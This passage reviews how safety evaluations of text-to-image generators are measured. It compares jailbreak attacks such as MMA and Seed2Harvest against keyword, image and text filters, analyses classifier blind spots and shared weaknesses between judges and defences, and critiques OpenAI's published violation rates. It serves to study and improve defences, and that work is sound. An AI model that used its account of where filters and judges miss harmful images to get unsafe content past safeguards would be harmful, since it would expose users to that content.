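An attack's success rate also depends on the filter. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* compares five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several filters, and four of those attacks are also in Jin and colleagues' test. MMA had the highest success rate of the five against a keyword filter (64%) and the lowest against a text classifier (23%).

The benchmark also includes the unaltered prompts, which show that some high rates are only partly due to the attack. With LAION's detector as the image filter, the strongest attack produced risky images for 79% of prompts, only 12 percentage points more than the unaltered prompts did (67%). The unaltered prompts often succeeded because the detector targets sexual content, and most of the 14 categories tested were about something else.

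### The choice of test prompts

When Jin and colleagues had the 4,703 prompts in the widely used I2P set relabelled, 36.3% were harmless, 35.1% concerned copyright, a category missing from the original labels, and 10.2% concerned politics or disinformation. The remaining 862 prompts, or 18%, covered all other harms, such as violence, nudity and hate. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. Because many of the prompts are harmless and common classifiers do not cover copyright, a low flagged fraction on the whole set is weak evidence that a defence works.

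However, a harmless prompt can produce a harmful image, so relabelling the prompts does not show how often I2P prompts produce harmful images. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested eight generators on 3,270 I2P prompts about pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity, and on average 32.0% of the images were risky. The share ranged from 22.4% for HiDream to 57.4% for Janus Pro. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*'s own prompts on the same subjects, the average was 74.1%.

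The researchers used LAION's detector for pornographic content and Q16 for the rest. Both miss many harmful images, so the true shares may be higher. The researchers had kept only prompts that produced risky images with Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which may have made the comparison less fair, but the average for the six generators not used in the selection was still 73.0%.

With no defence, these generators would have an average defence rate of 68% on I2P and about 26% on the newer prompts. A defence that halved the share of risky images in both tests would raise the rates to 84% and 63%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it worked much better on I2P.

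### CLIP score as a check on lost usefulness

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports CLIP scores for 3,000 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, to check whether a defence has made the generator worse at ordinary requests. This use of CLIP score is easier to justify than using it to measure harm, because the caption describes what the user wants with or without the defence. If the score falls when the defence is added, the images match ordinary requests less well, at least as far as CLIP can measure.

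The table compares nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt counts as risky if the judge flags either of its two images. FID here measures how much the images for harmless captions differ from those of the undefended generator, so a low value means little change.

| Defence | CLIP score | FID | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.97 | – | 0.976 | 0.742 | 0.852 | 0.737 |
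| Negative prompt | 29.83 | 15.82 | 0.859 | 0.245 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| SLD | 29.99 | 14.90 | 0.874 | 0.179 | 0.391 | 0.322 |
| Safree | 29.99 | 17.58 | 0.879 | 0.232 | 0.470 | 0.341 |
| UCE | 29.65 | 16.60 | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.730 | 0.439 |
| RECE | 28.35 | 23.05 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.513 | 0.294 |
| SPEED | 29.75 | 21.81 | 0.670 | 0.364 | 0.799 | 0.511 |
| SafetyDPO | 30.00 | 15.82 | 0.460 | 0.181 | 0.304 | 0.317 |
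| MACE | 25.08 | 36.52 | 0.190 | 0.011 | 0.096 | 0.153 |
| TRCE | 30.48 | 12.11 | 0.032 | 0.114 | 0.299 | 0.401 |

TRCE did better than MACE on pornography and lost 0.49 points of CLIP score, while MACE lost 5.89. If blank images score about 15.5 here, as they did in the *PATRONUS* results, MACE's loss is more than a third of the gap between the scores of undefended and blank images. But MACE had the lowest risk in the other three categories. This may be partly because it lost the ability to draw complicated scenes, but the CLIP score for harmless captions doesn't measure how much that contributed. Finding out would require looking at the images MACE draws from harmful prompts.

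The CLIP score does not predict how well the other defences protect users. SafetyDPO, SLD and Safree had CLIP scores within 0.01 of one another, but their risk for pornography ranged from 0.460 to 0.879. Very small changes in the score also mean little. In a separate test on images of political figures, SPEED's CLIP score of 31.01 was slightly above the undefended generator's, but the defence is unlikely to have improved ordinary pictures.

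*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats any CLIP score above 30 as a minimal loss from the 31.5 of an undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5. By that cut-off, TRCE would pass and SLD, at 29.99, would fail, but the undefended generator in the table started below 31.5. If we instead allow the same drop of 1.5 points, only RECE and MACE fail.

The check is most useful when a defence has ruined the generator. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues found such a case while developing *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a defence that retrains CLIP's encoders to give unsafe inputs vectors similar to those of safe ones. The judge flagged only 2.8% of the images from a version trained with a simplified objective, compared with 6.1% for Safe-CLIP, an earlier defence that left the generator working. But that version's average cosine on harmless captions was 0.096, compared with 0.266 for the undefended generator,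 and its FID had risen from 14.7 to 80.3.

CLIP score can miss subtler damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examines defended generators with competitive FID and CLIP scores. These generators consistently did worse than the undefended model on TIFA, the question-based metric, which was used to check the objects, attributes, counts and relationships in their images. This fits the controlled tests, in which CLIP scores hardly responded to changes in quantities or spatial terms.

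A more direct check is to test whether the generator can still draw particular things. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measures this with an erasure rate, the share of images in which a detector does not find a given concept. The rate should be high for the concept the defence removes and low for concepts it should leave alone. A generator that produced only blank images would have an erasure rate of 100% for every concept, including those it should still be able to draw.

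### One set of images, three classifiers

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compares four sets of prompts that look harmless but are meant to produce unsafe images. People wrote one set for a public challenge. Language models wrote the other three, using a human-written example, a description of a strategy, or both. The paper proposes the last method, Seed2Harvest. The table shows the percentage of images that each of three classifiers flagged.

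| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Models, with an example | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Models, with a strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Models, with both (Seed2Harvest) | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

The strategy-only prompts rank as the most dangerous with NudeNet and the least dangerous with the Stable Diffusion filter. Seed2Harvest ranks first with the filter and last with the other two classifiers. Its average over the three is the highest of the four sets, at 26.3%, but only because of the filter.

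Quaye and colleagues suggest that the strategy-only prompts were effective mainly for sexual content. That would explain a high NudeNet rate and a low Q16 rate, but not the Stable Diffusion filter's 1.5%, because that filter also detects sexual content. NudeNet and the filter classified at least half of these images differently. NudeNet may have flagged exposed body parts that the filter allows, or one of the two may have misclassified many images. Human labels for the new images would help decide between these explanations.

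The rates are even harder to interpret for bias. In the Seed2Harvest set, the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 40.7% of the images from bias prompts, slightly more than the 39.6% from sexual prompts. The filter is designed to detect sexual content, so it cannot have found that much bias. In one of the researchers' examples, the bias is unrelated to sexual content. A generator given the prompt "Friday Prayers" showed only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays.

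A classifier's threshold can differ even within one study. *TEA* (2026) uses NudeNet with a confidence threshold of 0.6 for most of its tests on explicit content but 0.45 for the MMA prompts, following earlier work. Its attack success rates can therefore be compared directly between defences tested on the same prompt set, but not between different prompt sets.

### Defences that learn from their judge

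NudeNet and Q16 labelled the generated images used to train ShieldCLIP, and they also judged the images in the first tests. The labels determined whether training preserved an image's vector or moved it towards that of a safe image. The classifiers therefore influenced what the defence learned, although Poppi and colleagues point out that the training formula does not use the classifiers' scores. In a check of 1,000 generated pairs, people agreed with 81% of the image labels.

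A shared blind spot is hard to notice in such a design. If the classifiers label a hateful caricature as safe, training preserves it, and the same classifiers then label similar images as safe in the test. Suppose an undefended generator produces 100 harmful images, of which the classifiers flag 60. A defence trained on their labels prevents 57 of these 60 but none of the other 40. The number of flagged images falls by 95%, from 60 to 3, but the number of harmful images falls by only 57%, from 100 to 43.

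Poppi and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks images against a written policy and had not been used in the labelling or training. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images flagged by NudeNet and Q16 before the slash and by LlavaGuard after it.

| Defence | I2P | ViSU | SneakyPrompt prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 / 24.8 | 24.6 / 21.1 | 40.0 / 70.7 |
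| SLD-Strong | 11.8 / 7.4 | 4.8 / 6.4 | 16.1 / 35.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8 / 11.5 | 4.1 / 1.5 | 11.7 / 12.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8 / 8.7 | 6.9 / 2.7 | 12.7 / 4.4 |
| SafetyDPO | 11.4 / 6.1 | 2.7 / 3.0 | 1.7 / 5.0 |
| DES | 3.9 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 3.3 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.1 / 0.6 |

ShieldCLIP ranked first in all three tests, which is good evidence that it did not merely learn to pass the classifiers that had labelled its training data. The order of all six defences stayed the same on I2P but changed on ViSU, the prompt set created with Safe-CLIP. On ViSU, SafetyDPO did better than Safe-CLIP when scored with NudeNet and Q16, and worse when scored with LlavaGuard.

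The judge also affects how dangerous the prompts appear. Without a defence, NudeNet and Q16 flagged about as many images from I2P as from the SneakyPrompt prompts, but LlavaGuard flagged almost three times as many from the SneakyPrompt prompts. Some reversals come from the prompts rather than the judge. SLD-Strong did better than Safe-CLIP on I2P and worse on the SneakyPrompt prompts with every judge used.

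Whether two defences tie can also depend on the classifier. NudeNet and Q16 flagged no images from either DES or ShieldCLIP on a fourth set of prompts, taken from Ring-A-Bell, but LlavaGuard flagged 7.5% of the images from DES and 1.3% of those from ShieldCLIP. All the percentages for this set are consistent with 80 images per defence, so LlavaGuard probably flagged six images from DES and one from ShieldCLIP.

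Twenty people also compared ShieldCLIP with three other defences in 1,200 pairs of images. With ties split equally, ShieldCLIP received 88.1% of the safety preferences against Safe-CLIP, 88.6% against SafeR-CLIP and 89.8% against SafetyDPO. It also received 74% to 78% of the preferences for keeping the meaning of the prompt. The comparison did not include DES, the closest competitor in most of the automatic tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

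The preference for ShieldCLIP is surprisingly strong given the automatic results. People must have found its image safer than Safe-CLIP's in at least 76% of comparisons, even if the other 23.8% were all ties. Yet NudeNet and Q16 had flagged only 6.1% of Safe-CLIP's images for prompts from the same dataset. People may have preferred the milder of two acceptable images, or the classifiers may have missed many harmful ones. Asking the annotators whether each image was harmful, as well as which was safer, would have distinguished these possibilities.

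A defence can also draw on the prompts used to test it. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reduced the average share of prompts that produced risky images from 79.0% to 11.9%, but its keywords came from the benchmark's own prompts. The list includes ordinary words such as "cash", "bag" and "store", so the filter might also block many harmless requests. The filter comparison reports only risky prompts, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

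### Rates for a deployed generator

Companies that offer image generators also publish such rates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports an automated test of the whole system, including its filters. The test used prompts designed to produce images that violate OpenAI's policies, so the results do not show how often violations occur in ordinary use. OpenAI has since listed a card for version 2.6.

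OpenAI sorted the outcomes into safe images, blocked requests with no image shown, and violating images that the filters would have let through. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
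| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

OpenAI's rate of safe output is 77.0%, while its defence rate, which also counts blocked requests, is 98.9%. Which category looks worst depends on the metric. Sexual prompts had by far the lowest share of safe images, but wrongdoing prompts led to violating images more than five times as often as sexual prompts did.

The three-way split separates blocking from safe generation, but it does not measure whether the safe images were useful. A picture of an empty room would count as safe whatever the user asked for. Because all the prompts were meant to cause violations, the rates also do not measure how often the system blocks harmless requests.

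The share of violating images shown fell from 1.64% for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, to 1.09% for the new version. Neither this fall nor the change in any single category was statistically significant. The rise in safe images from 75.2% to 77.0% was statistically significant, but blocked requests also fell, from 23.1% to 21.9%. The evidence that the new version blocks fewer requests is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shows fewer violating images.

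OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. Errors matter most among the images labelled safe, because there are so many of those images. If 1% of them were violations, the share of violating images shown would rise from 1.09% to about 1.86%. OpenAI does not state whether the labelling model is independent of the safety model that blocks images. If the two models share weaknesses, a violating image that gets past the safety model is also more likely to be labelled safe.
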